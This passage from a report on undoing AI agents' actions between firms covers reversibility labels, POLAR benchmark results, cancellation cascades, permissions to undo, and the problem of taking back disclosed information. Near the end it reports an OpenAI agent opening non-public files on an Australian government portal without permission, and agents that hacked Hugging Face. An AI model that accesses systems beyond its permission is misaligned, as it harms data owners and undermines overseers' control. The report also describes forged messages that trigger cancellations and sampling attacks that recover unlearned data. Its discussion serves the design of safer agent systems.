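| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.38 | 0.17 |

With telephone-company tasks included, POLAR improved the reward in 8 of 18 combinations of model and domain. On airline tasks, it helped the four weaker models and made the two strongest worse.

The retail losses probably come from blocking actions that customers wanted. POLAR most often blocked returns and exchanges of delivered goods, including 253 times with gpt-oss-120B. A customer who asks to return a lamp doesn't need the return to be reversible. Across all the tests, POLAR blocked 1,745 actions. In 910 cases it found no way to undo the call, and in 833 the curator had recorded an outside effect.

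The airline gains may have little to do with the search. Kang and colleagues ran a version of POLAR that accepted only exact inverses. The airline entries contain none, so this version refused almost every change. It raised Qwen3-8B's reward by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version in the same set of tests. Weaker models may make so many wrong changes that refusing nearly every change helps. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they have not shown that POLAR works better than refusing every change. They also never ran the undo sequences, so the tests don't show whether any would have worked.

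### Who is responsible for a wrong label?

POLAR depends on human labels almost as much as the registry does, because it can find only the undo steps that a curator has written down. But it checks the curator's conditions against the current state and names the calls that would undo an action, so a person can look for a missing step. The registry's records can include a compensation and a deadline for undoing, but these fields are optional. Waghmare and Sufi suggest that the two methods could be combined but have not tested this.

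If a registry label is wrong, the person who wrote it is responsible, or the firm is if it lowered the label and recorded a reason. That firm also has to make the backups and run the undo, since the software only checks that a backup has been confirmed. In POLAR, the curator is responsible. A language model can draft entries, but POLAR ignores them until the curator approves them. POLAR may still wrongly approve an order as reversible if the curator records that cancelling it returns the goods to stock but forgets that placing it also sends an email.

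Neither method makes the owner of the tool responsible. If the supplier stops giving refunds, the registry and the curator's entries will both be out of date, and the buyer's agent will still treat the deposit as refundable. The buyer then bears the loss, unless the supplier had agreed to the old terms.

The methods also differ in what they do with a tool that nobody has classified:

| Method | What happens with an unknown tool |
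|---|---|
| Reversibility Classes | The call is R4, so the agent needs explicit approval, even to look up a price |
| POLAR | The agent may read, but POLAR refuses any change |
| RAC | If a language model finds no compensation either, RAC treats the tool as harmless |

Reversibility Classes lets a trusted server's hints lower the class of an unknown tool. POLAR identifies read-only tools from their descriptions, which is safe in a benchmark, but a tool on an untrusted server could pass the check with a false description.

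The first two methods are safer than RAC's, but an agent that deals with a new supplier every week will mostly encounter unknown tools. Its owner would have to approve nearly every purchase, pay someone to study each supplier's terms, or find suppliers willing to be bound by their own labels.

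## How would an undo travel between the agents of different firms?

A supplier that honoured its own labels could still undo only its own part of a deal. By the time the buyer's agent cancels an order, the supplier may have bought steel for it, and the steel company may have bought ore. The buyer's agent doesn't deal with the steel company or the ore seller, so the supplier has to pass the cancellation to the steel company, which has to pass it to the ore seller.

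### One coordinator or a chain of neighbours

In the buyer's saga, one program runs every compensation, because the buyer's agent took every step itself and has them all in its log.

Between firms, a chain is more common. The buyer has a contract with the supplier, the supplier has one with the steel company, and the buyer normally has no claim on the steel company. Each firm in effect runs its own saga. When the buyer cancels, the supplier decides whether to cancel the steel, and the steel company decides whether to cancel the ore. Cancellation requests pass outwards from firm to firm, and refunds come back along the same route.

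Firms have good reasons for this arrangement. A supplier that revealed its sources and prices would make it easy for the buyer to bypass it next time. The supplier may also buy steel once a month for all its customers, so no single purchase belongs to the buyer's order. And a steel company would be unwise to cancel contracts at the request of someone who isn't its customer.

Compared with a single coordinator, however, a chain lacks:

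- A shared transaction identifier. The supplier may file the deal as order 1187 and the steel company as order S-302. Only the supplier can tell that one led to the other, and only if it recorded the link.
- A shared log. Each firm records what its own agents did, and nobody can join the records into one history.
- Authority over the other firms. The buyer can ask for a cancellation but cannot carry it out.

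*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan et al., 2026), a framework the Gradient Institute wrote for Australia's industry department, sorts systems of agents by who governs them. One organisation may control every agent, several may work under agreed rules, or agents may meet on public infrastructure with no central authority. A single coordinator can reach every agent it needs to only in the first case. Once a firm has made a commitment to another firm, it must rely on cooperation, contractual disputes or the law to undo it, and all of these are slow.

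Firms that agree on common rules can close some of the gaps. Reid and colleagues suggest a shared system of agent identities and a joint log that reveals tampering, in which each firm signs the entries for its own agents. A signature shows that a firm vouches for an entry, but not that the entry is true. The steel company could sign "order cancelled" and deliver the steel anyway, though the supplier would then have good evidence for a complaint.

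### How one mistaken order spreads

Suppose the buyer's agent places an order by mistake, and each order leads the firm that receives it to place two more. The supplier places 2 orders, the firms that receive them place 4 between them, and the numbers continue with 8, 16 and 32. After *h* hops, the number of follow-on orders is

2 + 4 + … + 2ʰ = 2ʰ⁺¹ − 2,

which is 62 after five hops. If each cancellation has a 95% chance of success and the outcomes are independent, the chance that all 62 succeed is 0.95⁶² ≈ 4%.

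| Hops before anyone notices | Orders to cancel | All succeed, at 95% each | All succeed, at 99% each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 90% | 98% |
| 2 | 6 | 74% | 94% |
| 3 | 14 | 49% | 87% |
| 4 | 30 | 21% | 74% |
| 5 | 62 | 4% | 54% |

A coordinator that could reach all 62 firms would be left with about three failures on average. In a chain, more orders stay in place, because a firm whose customer cannot cancel still has to deliver and so keeps its own purchases. The expected number of successful cancellations is then

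1.9 + 1.9² + 1.9³ + 1.9⁴ + 1.9⁵ ≈ 50,

where 1.9 is two orders times 95%. About 12 orders stay in place, although only two or three firms have refused.

Those 12 orders are not all wasted. If the steel company refuses to cancel, it still needs its ore. The supplier takes the loss, because it has to pay for steel it bought to fill an order that has since been canceled.

These numbers are only an illustration. In practice, failures would probably cluster, since a firm that refuses one cancellation may refuse them all. The chance of a complete undo would then be higher than 4%, but an incomplete undo would leave more orders uncancelled.

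A complete undo is also often unnecessary. The supplier could keep the steel for its next customer, and the cascade would stop there. Cancellation fees help too, because they fix in advance how much of the loss passes back along the chain. Suppose the buyer's cancellation fee is $500, the supplier spent $3,000 of the buyer's deposit on steel, and the steel company refunds only $2,000. The supplier loses $1,000 on the steel but keeps the fee, so it ends up $500 worse off. The buyer loses only the $500 fee, whatever happens further along the chain.

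Brian Randell described a related problem, the domino effect, in the 1970s. Suppose several programs exchange messages, and each saves its own restart points. If one program fails and goes back to its last restart point, the messages it has sent since then are no longer valid. The programs that received them must go back too, which cancels some of their own messages, and in the worst case every program returns to the beginning. Programs under common control can avoid this by saving their restart points together.

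Firms cannot arrange common restart points with strangers, but the damage is limited because nobody can force them back to an earlier state. Each firm compares the cost of cancelling its own purchases with the cost of keeping them, and may well keep them.

### Machine-speed deals and cancellation windows

The number of hops depends on how quickly the agents place orders. If each agent takes a minute to place its follow-on orders, five hops take five minutes, and someone who checks the buyer's orders once an hour will normally find the mistake too late.

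Firms can agree on a cancellation window, a period in which either side may withdraw. Reid and colleagues recommend such windows for high-value commitments but warn that they work only at human speed. They also suggest clearance periods, in which a deal does not clear until people on both sides have had time to intervene. The two measures have different effects on a cascade. Suppose a person notices the mistake after half an hour:

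- With a one-hour cancellation window, the other firms can act immediately, so all 62 orders may already exist. Each can be cancelled on paper, but somebody has to pass on every request.
- With a one-hour clearance period, during which firms do not act on an order, no follow-on orders exist yet. The buyer cancels one order.

A clearance period also slows down legitimate business. Five hops that would have taken five minutes take at least five hours.

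Firms could also require a person to approve orders above a certain value, though Reid and colleagues say this reduces speed and scale. The rule also misses cascades of small orders. If each follow-on order is worth $300 and every firm reviews only orders above $1,000, then 62 orders worth $18,600 in total go through without human review, and no single firm sees the total.

Each firm also needs a longer cancellation window from its seller than it gives its customer. Suppose the buyer can cancel for 24 hours, and each firm needs up to an hour to pass on a cancellation. The supplier then needs a 25-hour window for its steel, the steel company needs 26 hours for its ore, and firms at the fifth hop need 29 hours. If the steel company allows only 12 hours, the supplier bears the risk for the rest of the day. An agent that checks its seller's cancellation terms before it accepts a customer's order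 can avoid this risk or charge for it.

A mistake can come from a late message as well as from a bad decision by the agent. Reid and colleagues describe a procurement agent that has permission to spend $20,000 on server hardware and negotiates for several days. If its owner withdraws that permission and the message arrives late, the agent may still close the deal, and the seller may already have shipped goods or hired subcontractors. Before either agent commits, the two could exchange a structured statement of the terms for people and monitoring software to check.

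Long chains of deals made at machine speed are still mostly a projection. Reid and colleagues report that Pactum's agents negotiate with suppliers on behalf of Walmart, within set limits, but people negotiate for the suppliers. HappyRobot's agents negotiate freight rates with carriers, which are also mostly represented by people. A person on one side slows a cascade, much as a clearance period does.

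### What does "cancelled" promise?

Agents from different firms need a common way to ask for a cancellation. Eberhardt and Habiba (2026), in *From Conversations to Commitments*, a design study of deals between firms' agents, describe what the main protocols are for:

| Protocol | Role |
|---|---|
| Agent2Agent (A2A) | Agents find one another, assign tasks and exchange messages about them |
| Universal Commerce Protocol and Agentic Commerce Protocol | Agents and sellers handle commercial exchanges |
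| Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) | Firms check mandates, which record what an agent has permission to do |

Firms that use A2A must still decide the commercial terms, who may commit an organisation, and how long anyone keeps the evidence. An agent therefore has to look in the contract for its right to a refund.

A2A lets an agent cancel a task it has given to another agent, but cancelling the task does not necessarily cancel the deal. Suppose a buyer's agent asks a hotel's agent to book a room, then sends a cancellation request. The request arrives after the hotel's agent has entered the booking in the reservation system but before it has replied. If the hotel's agent simply stops working and marks the task as cancelled, the room is still booked.

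The buyer's agent would therefore need separate evidence for each conclusion that it might draw from the status:

| What the buyer might conclude | Evidence it would need |
|---|---|
| The hotel never made the booking | The reservation system's record of the request |
| The hotel has released the room | A cancellation reference for that booking |
| The buyer owes nothing | The cancellation terms, and confirmation of any fee |
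| The buyer has its money back | A refund in the buyer's account |
| The hotel has cancelled its own follow-on orders | Normally none, since the buyer cannot see them |

Two firms can also use the same word differently. One may use "cancelled" to mean that no further work will take place, while another uses it to mean that the customer has received a refund. Reid and colleagues call this semantic divergence and point out that a common message format doesn't prevent it, because firms can still interpret fields such as "deadline" or "authorised" differently. They recommend that firms agree on definitions in advance. Otherwise, both agents could honestly report a successful cancellation while disagreeing about who owes money.

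If a buyer claims that its agent had no authority to order, an AP2 mandate, which records the buyer's permission, may settle the dispute. But Eberhardt and Habiba note that a valid mandate doesn't by itself show that the agent accepted the version of the offer that the mandate covered.

A permission record is also poor evidence of what the user wanted. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) discusses Verifiable Intent, an open standard that Mastercard and Google released in early 2026. The standard cryptographically ties a purchase to limits such as the amount, merchant and time window, and it carries the user's open-ended instructions without claiming to enforce them. If an agent buys an unsuitable laptop within its budget, the record can show that the agent kept to the limits, but no cryptographic check can determine whether the laptop suited the user.

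### An airline and three hotels

Eberhardt and Habiba use a hypothetical booking to show how two firms could at least agree on whether a deal exists. An airline needs 300 rooms after a flight disruption, and one hotel can supply 120. The hotel asks 640 dirhams a room, the airline offers 560, and the hotel makes a final offer of 600, or 72,000 dirhams for all 120.

1. The airline's software sets aside 72,000 dirhams from its budget and, in the same local transaction, records its acceptance of that exact version of the offer.
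2. The hotel's software records one final decision. It either confirms and allocates the rooms, or closes the offer, after which it can no longer confirm that version.
3. The airline's software treats the money as committed if the hotel confirms, and releases it if the hotel closes.

Suppose the hotel confirms, but the message is delayed until after the deadline. The airline must keep the money set aside, because it can't tell from the silence whether the hotel declined. Eberhardt and Habiba checked this rule in a small computer model. When they let the airline release its money at the deadline, it could end up with a confirmed booking and no money reserved to pay for it.

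The rule can leave the airline waiting, as two-phase commit does, but it keeps part of the airline's own budget locked and never gives the airline control of the hotel's rooms.

The offer must also include its cancellation charges. If the software cannot calculate the deal's maximum cost, it does not accept the offer automatically. This gives the airline an upper limit on the residue before it commits. However, the design covers only making a deal. Any change to a confirmed booking needs a new version that the hotel must also confirm, and the design does not cover cancellation by a third party.

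The other 180 rooms make the problem harder. Three hotels respond to the airline, which has a budget of 200,000 dirhams:

| Hotel | Rooms | Price per room | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 | 600 | 72,000 |
| B | 100 | 580 | 58,000 |
| C | 80 | 650 | 52,000 |

The total is 182,000 dirhams, so all three bookings fit the budget. Each hotel must see only its own deal. If hotel C learned late in the evening that the airline was still 80 rooms short, it could raise its price. The airline therefore keeps a separate record of its messages with each hotel, and a private, signed record that links all three records. Nothing in a hotel's records refers to the other hotels.

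Suppose the flight departs after all and the airline wants to cancel everything. Only the airline's systems record that the three bookings belong together, so the airline has to send three cancellations. It can act as a coordinator for its own bookings, but if hotel B has already ordered extra breakfasts, hotel B has to cancel those itself. The undo is again a chain, in which each firm coordinates the cancellation of its own orders.

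Eberhardt and Habiba conclude that records shared between competing sellers become separate two-party records, whatever technology the firms use, because the buyer has to hide the information that would link them. They do not extend this conclusion to firms that cooperate on one deal, such as a buyer, a supplier and an inspection service, which might agree to share a record.

They had hoped to show that a shared record makes recovery easier. In this case, the record might help only inside the airline, where an auditor could use it to reconstruct the decision later. They acknowledge that ordinary two-party messages could provide the same evidence if the airline also kept the links. They have built the part that carries messages between agents, but not the part that would control the money and the rooms.

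### Asking every system to support an undo

A more ambitious approach is to change the systems that agents deal with. In *Tracking State Footprints*, Mraz, Şerban and colleagues (2027) define an agent's footprint as everything it has read or changed while doing a task. Each task would carry a transaction identifier to every system it touches. If an agent delegates part of its work to another agent, that part would get an identifier nested inside the first, so that the software could undo the part without undoing the whole. If a task fails, the software would undo its changes and any work that relied on them, and leave unrelated work alone.

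An undo between firms requires outside systems to cooperate, so Mraz and colleagues propose five primitives, or basic operations, for those systems. The table applies them to the buyer's order.

| Proposed primitive | In the supplier's case | Difficulty between firms |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a transaction identifier, pass it on to further calls, and reverse everything done under it | Cancelling the order also cancels the steel | The supplier must let a customer's cancellation reach its own contracts |
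| Make changes tentative until the agent confirms them, or provide a compensation | The order lapses unless the buyer confirms it | The supplier keeps goods off the market while it waits |
| Make a change only if the facts the agent read still hold | The order goes through only if the price is the same | Small, since the supplier checks only its own records |
| Declare whether an operation is read-only, idempotent or reversible, and name its inverse | "Place order" names "cancel order" | The declaration may be false or out of date |
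| Offer cheap copies of the data that agents can try changes on and later merge | Two agents each try out an order on a private copy | A second copy of the stock record does not create more stock |

Mraz and colleagues consider the copies the most important of the five. That makes sense for program code, where two agents can work on separate copies and merge the results, but copies are much less useful when two buyers want the last pallet. Between firms, the conditional change seems the most practical, because it requires the least from the supplier and prevents some mistakes that would otherwise need an undo.

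The shared identifier conflicts with the airline's need for secrecy. If the airline sent all three hotels the same identifier, they could compare records and discover that they were serving one emergency. The airline could give each hotel a different identifier and keep the list private, but then neither the hotels nor the suppliers further along could use an identifier to find the rest of the transaction. Each firm could still use its identifier to match a cancellation to the right order, but the firms would have to pass the cancellation on themselves.

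Mraz and colleagues present all this as a vision, and their experiments cover only four coding tasks. On one task, agents that worked one at a time made no errors. Agents that worked in parallel finished about 40% sooner but overwrote each other's files or relied on code that another agent had removed. The researchers returned the failed plan to the planning agent, which looked for the dependencies it had missed and wrote a new plan. The new plan succeeded and was still 1.23 times as fast as working one at a time. This result supports tracking what agents read and change, but it is little evidence about trade between firms, since the coding agents shared files that their software could inspect and restore.

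### Who may order the undo?

Researchers have proposed different rules for whether an agent that has permission to book a hotel room also has permission to cancel the booking.

Agents often prove their authority with a capability token, a digital permit specifying what its holder may do. Bhatia and Neuman want whoever issues a token to decide the compensation at that moment and write it into the token. When one firm's agent passes work to another's, the receiving agent gets the token but not the plan. SagaLLM keeps its compensations in the plan, so the receiving agent would have no remedy to carry out.

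Their example is a flat rental. A user allows an assistant agent to pay a holding deposit and send only the necessary documents. The user forfeits the deposit if the application is not completed. The assistant pays the deposit and sends the documents to the letting agency's agent, which then demands the user's full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor detects that this exceeds what the user permitted and stops the process. The monitor has worked correctly, but the user has lost both the deposit and the flat.

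Bhatia and Neuman acknowledge that no compensating action can return this deposit, so a remedy in the token would not have helped. They argue that before stopping, the system should have told the user what was done, what it could undo, what was still pending and what was irreversible. The user could then have negotiated with the agency, or decided that the flat was worth the loss of privacy.

The token has other limits. It can let the agency's agent cancel a pending charge on the user's account, but the user cannot write a token that entitles anyone to the agency's money. Many tokens can also be checked offline, without contacting the issuer. This is convenient, but it makes it hard for the issuer to tell every holder that the deal is off. In the cascade of 62 orders, the holders would have to keep checking with a central service, which would have to be running whenever anyone wanted to trade.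 Bhatia and Neuman also leave open who is legally responsible for carrying out the remedy when one firm's agent issued the token and another's caused the failure.

Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, proposes a simpler rule. If a policy allows an action under some condition, it also allows the compensation if that condition later stops holding. An agent that may book a room for a planned trip may therefore cancel the booking if the trip is called off. A central component decides whether an agent may act, and four others enforce the decision for networks, identities, devices and data. Tallam classes actions as compensable, partly compensable or non-compensable, and requires explicit permission for the non-compensable ones.

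Implied permission to cancel saves time, since the agent doesn't have to find its owner before a refund deadline. But cancelling can do more harm than booking. Suppose an agent buys a $200 plane ticket, then reads a forged message saying that the trip is off. It cancels under its implied permission, and a new ticket costs $900. The rule's safety therefore depends on how reliably the agent can check whether the condition still holds. The implied permission also has to last long enough. Under Tallam's design, permissions that one agent passes to another expire, so an agent with one hour to book might need an exception to cancel the next day.

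Zhang, the designer of Agent libOS, takes the opposite position and would require each compensation to have its own permission, check on what information leaves the system, and audit record. The software has no function for running compensations yet.

This treats a cancellation as a new message to another firm, which can cost money, reveal information or go out twice. In Agent libOS, an agent also uses up a one-time permission when it makes a call with an unknown outcome. If its booking request times out, it has no permission left to send another, and under Zhang's rule it would need a new permission to cancel. Getting that permission takes time, so an agent whose owner is asleep may miss a free cancellation period that ends at midnight.

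| | Source of the permission to undo | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Bhatia and Neuman | The token for the original action | Issuers cannot easily reach or update every token |
| Tallam | The policy that allowed the action | A false report can trigger a harmful cancellation |
| Zhang | A separate permission | The agent may miss a deadline while it waits |

A firm could combine these by approving the booking and its cancellation together but with separate limits. The agent might have permission to book one room for up to $200, and to cancel that booking before Friday for a fee of up to $20. The agent could then cancel at night without asking, and a forged message could cost the firm at most the fee and the price of a new room.

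None of the three has been tested in a working system. Bhatia and Neuman wrote a position paper, Tallam has built only the core that makes decisions, and Zhang's compensations do not exist yet. The rules also determine only whether an owner allows its agent to ask for an undo, and the hotel still decides whether to grant it.

### Does cheap undo invite carelessness?

Bhatia and Neuman warn that reliable compensation could make agents less careful. Users tire of confirming every action, so developers have a reason to ask less often. If an agent can easily undo its mistakes, its developer may let it act on weaker evidence of what the user wants. Economists call it moral hazard when people take more risks because someone else bears part of the loss.

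A simple calculation shows how this could work. Suppose an order has a probability *p* of being wrong, a wrong order costs the buyer *L*, and interrupting the user costs *c*. It pays the buyer to ask only if

p × L > c.

If *c* is $1 and a wrong order costs $500, the agent should ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above 0.2%. If cheap cancellation cuts the loss to $5, it should ask only when the chance is above 20%, so it will place some orders without asking even though they have nearly a one-in-five chance of being wrong. This is sensible for the buyer, but if each cancelled order costs the supplier $50 in lost sales, such an order costs the supplier almost $10 on average, which a $1 question would have avoided.

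Mraz and colleagues see the same behaviour differently. They expect agents to try many things in parallel and later abandon, retry or compensate for many of them, and they want outside systems to adapt. Adapting is reasonable when an abandoned attempt wastes only computing time. But a hotel that holds its last room for ten agents in turn, nine of which cancel, may lose a night's income.

Bhatia and Neuman call the effect a hypothesis. Nobody has measured it in working systems of agents, and researchers still debate a similar claim in road safety, that drivers with seatbelts and better brakes take more risks. The calculation shows that developers would have an incentive, but not that they act on it. Many may keep asking for confirmation because their customers dislike mistakes, even ones that are easy to reverse.

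Bhatia and Neuman propose that each compensation leave a permanent mark on the reputation of the agent that caused the failure, even if the undo was complete. But an agent that cancels freight because the storage company is full hasn't been careless, and penalizing every cancellation would give it a reason to leave a bad deal in place. Reid and colleagues also point out that reputation depends on lasting identities, because otherwise an agent with a poor record can return under a new name.

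A cancellation fee is simpler. A $50 fee would cover the supplier's losses and raise the buyer's cost of a wrong order from $5 to $55. The agent should then ask whenever the chance of a mistake is above about 2%.

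## Can disclosed information be taken back?

Agents usually have to reveal something to make a deal, such as a budget, a customer's address or a design. If a buyer's agent later cancels, a $50 fee can compensate the supplier for lost sales, but the supplier still knows what the agent told it.

A firm that sends information back still knows it, whereas a buyer who returns goods no longer has them. Because information is easy to copy, the receiver may also have passed it on long before anyone cancels. Even a receiver that has deleted every copy has trouble proving it, because deletion leaves no evidence comparable to a refund in a bank account. Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025) write in *NDAI Agreements* that "disclosed knowledge cannot typically be undisclosed". For these reasons, Waghmare and Sufi put disclosure in R4, their worst class.

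### What the seller remembers

Suppose two agents negotiate the price of a machine part. The part costs the seller $60 to make, the buyer will pay up to $100, and neither side knows the other's figure. They agree on $80, which splits the $40 gain evenly, and the buyer pays. While discussing delivery, the buyer's agent mentions that its owner had approved anything up to $100. The seller then finds it can't meet the delivery date, so it refunds the $80 and returns the part to stock, and both firms mark the order as cancelled. The accounts and the stock record are now as they were before the sale.

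A week later, the buyer's agent returns for the same part, and the seller opens at $99. If the buyer accepts, it gains $1 per part instead of $20. At 500 parts a year, the remark costs the buyer $9,500 annually.

This history passes Korth and colleagues' test if the test covers only the stock and the accounts. It fails if the test also covers the second order, because without the cancelled deal the price would probably have been $80 again. The connection would not appear in any database, since the seller's agent could remember the number without reading a stored record of the first order.

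### Logs, memories and trained models

The buyer's remark goes first into the seller's logs. Copies may also exist in the seller's backups, in a service that monitors the seller's agent, and on the servers of the company that provides the agent's language model. A cooperative seller can delete the copies it controls and ask the other companies to delete theirs.

However, a saga can't recover from a crash without its log, and both firms may need the messages if they later disagree about a refund. One compromise is to keep sensitive values in a separate store that deletes them after a few days, and to log only a reference to them. The log would then show that the buyer disclosed its limit on Tuesday, but not what the limit was. The seller could also encrypt each record and destroy the key when the deal ends, which makes the copies in old backups unreadable too. Neither measure affects a readable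 copy that someone has saved elsewhere.

An agent's memory is harder to clean. The text a model is working with disappears when the session ends, but many agents save notes for later sessions, and these may contain conclusions instead of the original words. If the seller's agent has written "this customer accepts high prices", a search for "$100" won't find the note. The seller would need a record of which notes came from which messages, such as the footprint that Mraz and colleagues propose. Starting the next negotiation with a new agent that has no notes works better, unless the seller has already changed its price list or a sales manager has read the conversation.

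If the seller has trained a model on its conversations, the information may have affected the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. A single remark may leave no usable trace, but if it leaves one, nobody can simply find and delete the relevant number. The reliable remedy is to restore a version of the model from before the training and retrain it without the conversation, which is expensive for a large model.

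Machine unlearning is a cheaper approach that adjusts the finished model so that it no longer produces the unwanted information. The evidence so far suggests that it often hides information without removing it:

- Doshi and Stickland (2024), in *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, tested two methods and found that rephrasing a question or adding a few examples could raise a model's score on the supposedly forgotten material more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data brought back almost all of the original performance.
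- *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (2025) likewise reports that a little further training can quickly restore what a model seemed to have forgotten.
- *Leak@k* (2025) reports that models which pass a test based on their single most likely answer still reveal the information when someone samples many answers.

Sampling a model many times can expose a fact that it rarely reveals. If the model reveals the fact in 1% of its answers, the chance that it does so at least once in 300 answers is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 95%. *REBEL* (2026) automates the attack with an evolutionary search for hidden knowledge. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) aims for stronger unlearning that survives further training.

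The buyer also has no good way to check the seller's model for the disclosed information. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024), in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, found that tests for whether a text was in a model's training data barely beat guessing in most settings. Researchers are working on unlearning that an outsider can check, as in *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026). But even a perfect audit of one model would not cover the seller's notes or any model the seller didn't offer for inspection.

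### Changing the facts, restricting use, and paying

Sometimes the owner can make leaked information worthless. If an agent sends a password to the wrong firm, the owner can change the password, and a bank can replace a leaked card number. This comes closest to a true undo, as long as nobody used the information before the change. The buyer in the example can't just announce a new limit of $82, because the seller would have no reason to believe it. But if the buyer finds another firm that sells the part for $85, the first seller can't charge much more than that, and the leak costs the buyer about $5 a part instead of $19.

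The law can also restrict what a receiver does with information. In US federal lawsuits, each side has to give the other large numbers of documents, and a lawyer may include a confidential letter to a client by mistake. Rule 502(b) of the Federal Rules of Evidence says that such a mistake does not waive the letter's protection if the sender took reasonable steps to prevent it and acted promptly to correct it. Under Rule 26(b)(5)(B) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, once the sender has notified the other side, the other side must:

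- promptly return, set aside or destroy the letter and any copies
- not use or disclose it until the court has settled the claim
- take reasonable steps to retrieve it from anyone it has already passed it to.

The opposing lawyers still remember the letter, but the rule works fairly well because they mainly want to use the letter as evidence, and a judge can exclude it. No judge can stop a seller from using disclosed information to choose an opening price.

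Under the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, a person can ask a firm to erase personal data, and Article 19 then requires the firm to tell every recipient to whom it disclosed the data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. If the firm made the data public, Article 17 requires it to take reasonable steps to inform others who are processing it. These duties resemble a cancellation passed along a chain of firms and have the same weakness, because a notice doesn't prove that anyone erased anything, and a recipient may have its own legal grounds for keeping the data. The GDPR also protects only information about people, so it doesn't cover a company's price limit.

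Money can compensate for the harm when nothing else works, but the harm is hard to measure because a seller may open at $99 for many reasons, such as a rise in the price of steel. Firms can avoid disputes over the amount by fixing a sum in a confidentiality agreement, though the injured firm must still prove the breach. In the example, the seller hasn't breached anything, because the buyer's own agent volunteered the number. The buyer could only seek compensation from whoever supplied its agent or from an insurer, and bonded cover for agents may exclude leaks.

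### How long discovery can take

All of these remedies work better if the owner acts quickly, but an owner may not learn of a disclosure for months. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending opened non-public files on an Australian government portal for statistics about Medicare, the national health insurance system. The table uses dates from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on emails and text messages tabled in parliament.

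| Date in Australia, 2026 | Event | Days since access |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent opens the files | 0 |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has the incident on record | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails an address for security tips from the public | 83 |
| 11 September | Staff at the agency that runs the portal read the email | 84 |
| 15 September | The agency confirms the weakness in its system | 88 |

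OpenAI found the incident by reviewing billions of past runs. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* reports that the review followed the discovery that OpenAI's agents had hacked Hugging Face, a US technology firm. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026) reports that Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, agreed that the breach might have stayed undiscovered without the company's email. The longest delay therefore came before anyone knew of the breach, but OpenAI then took 29 days to send the email.

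The harm seems to have been limited. According to Infobae's *Australia obligará a OpenAI y a otras empresas de IA* (2026), the agent copied internal files and health statistics that did not identify individuals, and the government believes no personal data leaked.

Early accounts of a leak can also be wrong. In an email of 10 September, OpenAI said its review had found no evidence that the agent accessed credentials, such as passwords. The company's later statement, reported in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), lists credentials among the material the agent retrieved. An agency that relied on the email would have had no reason to change its credentials. At the inquiry, Kwon said the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". That is good advice if the receiver treats a first report as provisional.

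Monitoring can shorten the delay. Infobae reports that OpenAI now monitors its models in real time during tests, which allowed it to notify the state of New South Wales of another case of unauthorised access within 48 hours. The Australian government plans to make reporting such incidents mandatory.

The agent had no permission to open the files, so the case differs from a negotiation in which an agent reveals too much. A firm whose agent leaks a price limit has the message in its own log and could find it the same day if someone looks, but it may never learn what the other firm did with the information.

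### Revealing less before the deal

Because no compensating transaction can undo a disclosure, Zhang and colleagues' ordering would place it late in the saga, after the steps that might fail. But a negotiation often needs the disclosure first. An investor will not pay for an invention without seeing it, and an inventor who shows it may get nothing, a problem the economist Kenneth Arrow described.

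Disclosing information in stages reduces the risk. A firm selling a $10,000 data set could deliver it in ten parts and wait for payment after each, so the buyer never holds more than $1,000 of data it hasn't paid for. In the price negotiation, the buyer's agent could offer $70, then $75, without stating its limit. But some information can't be usefully split, because one sentence reveals all of it.

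Cryptography offers another option, the zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. An inventor could prove that a process reaches a certain output without showing how. Stephenson and colleagues see two problems with this. The buyer learns only about the properties it asked about, so someone who buys a machine proven to lift 10,000 pounds may get an elephant. The existence of a solution can also be valuable information in itself, because rivals then know that the problem is worth pursuing.

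### Agents that inspect and forget

A buyer could send an agent to inspect information and then erase the agent's memory of whatever it doesn't buy. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* (2024) describes a simulated marketplace that works like this. Sellers give a buyer's agent temporary access, and the agent judges whether the material helps with its owner's question. In the experiments, inspection led to better results, as did larger budgets. Biases also led the language models to make irrational purchases.

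*Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (2026) extends the method by letting the model that inspects the goods consult the market through a second model before it decides. The second model may do the same. This could help with a technical document that the first model can't judge alone.

The seller has to trust that the agent forgets what it read. A simulation can guarantee this, but a buyer that runs the agent on its own computer could save a copy of everything the agent reads. The agent also must not give the buyer a detailed explanation of why it declined, since that could contain most of the information.

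### Bargaining inside sealed hardware

Stephenson and colleagues propose running both sides' agents in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of a processor that keeps a program's data hidden even from the owner of the machine. The hardware can also issue an attestation, a signed proof of which program is running, so both firms can check in advance that the program deletes everything if there is no deal. The method has five steps:

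1. The buyer and the seller both agree to use the sealed program. If either refuses, they bargain in the ordinary way.
2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
3. Inside the program, the seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
4. If both accept, the program releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
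5. If either declines, or an agreed time runs out, the program deletes the session.

This amounts to a rollback because the disclosure is provisional until the deal commits. It works only if everything that reads the secret is inside. An agent that sent its text to a language model on an outside server would disclose the secret to that server's owner.

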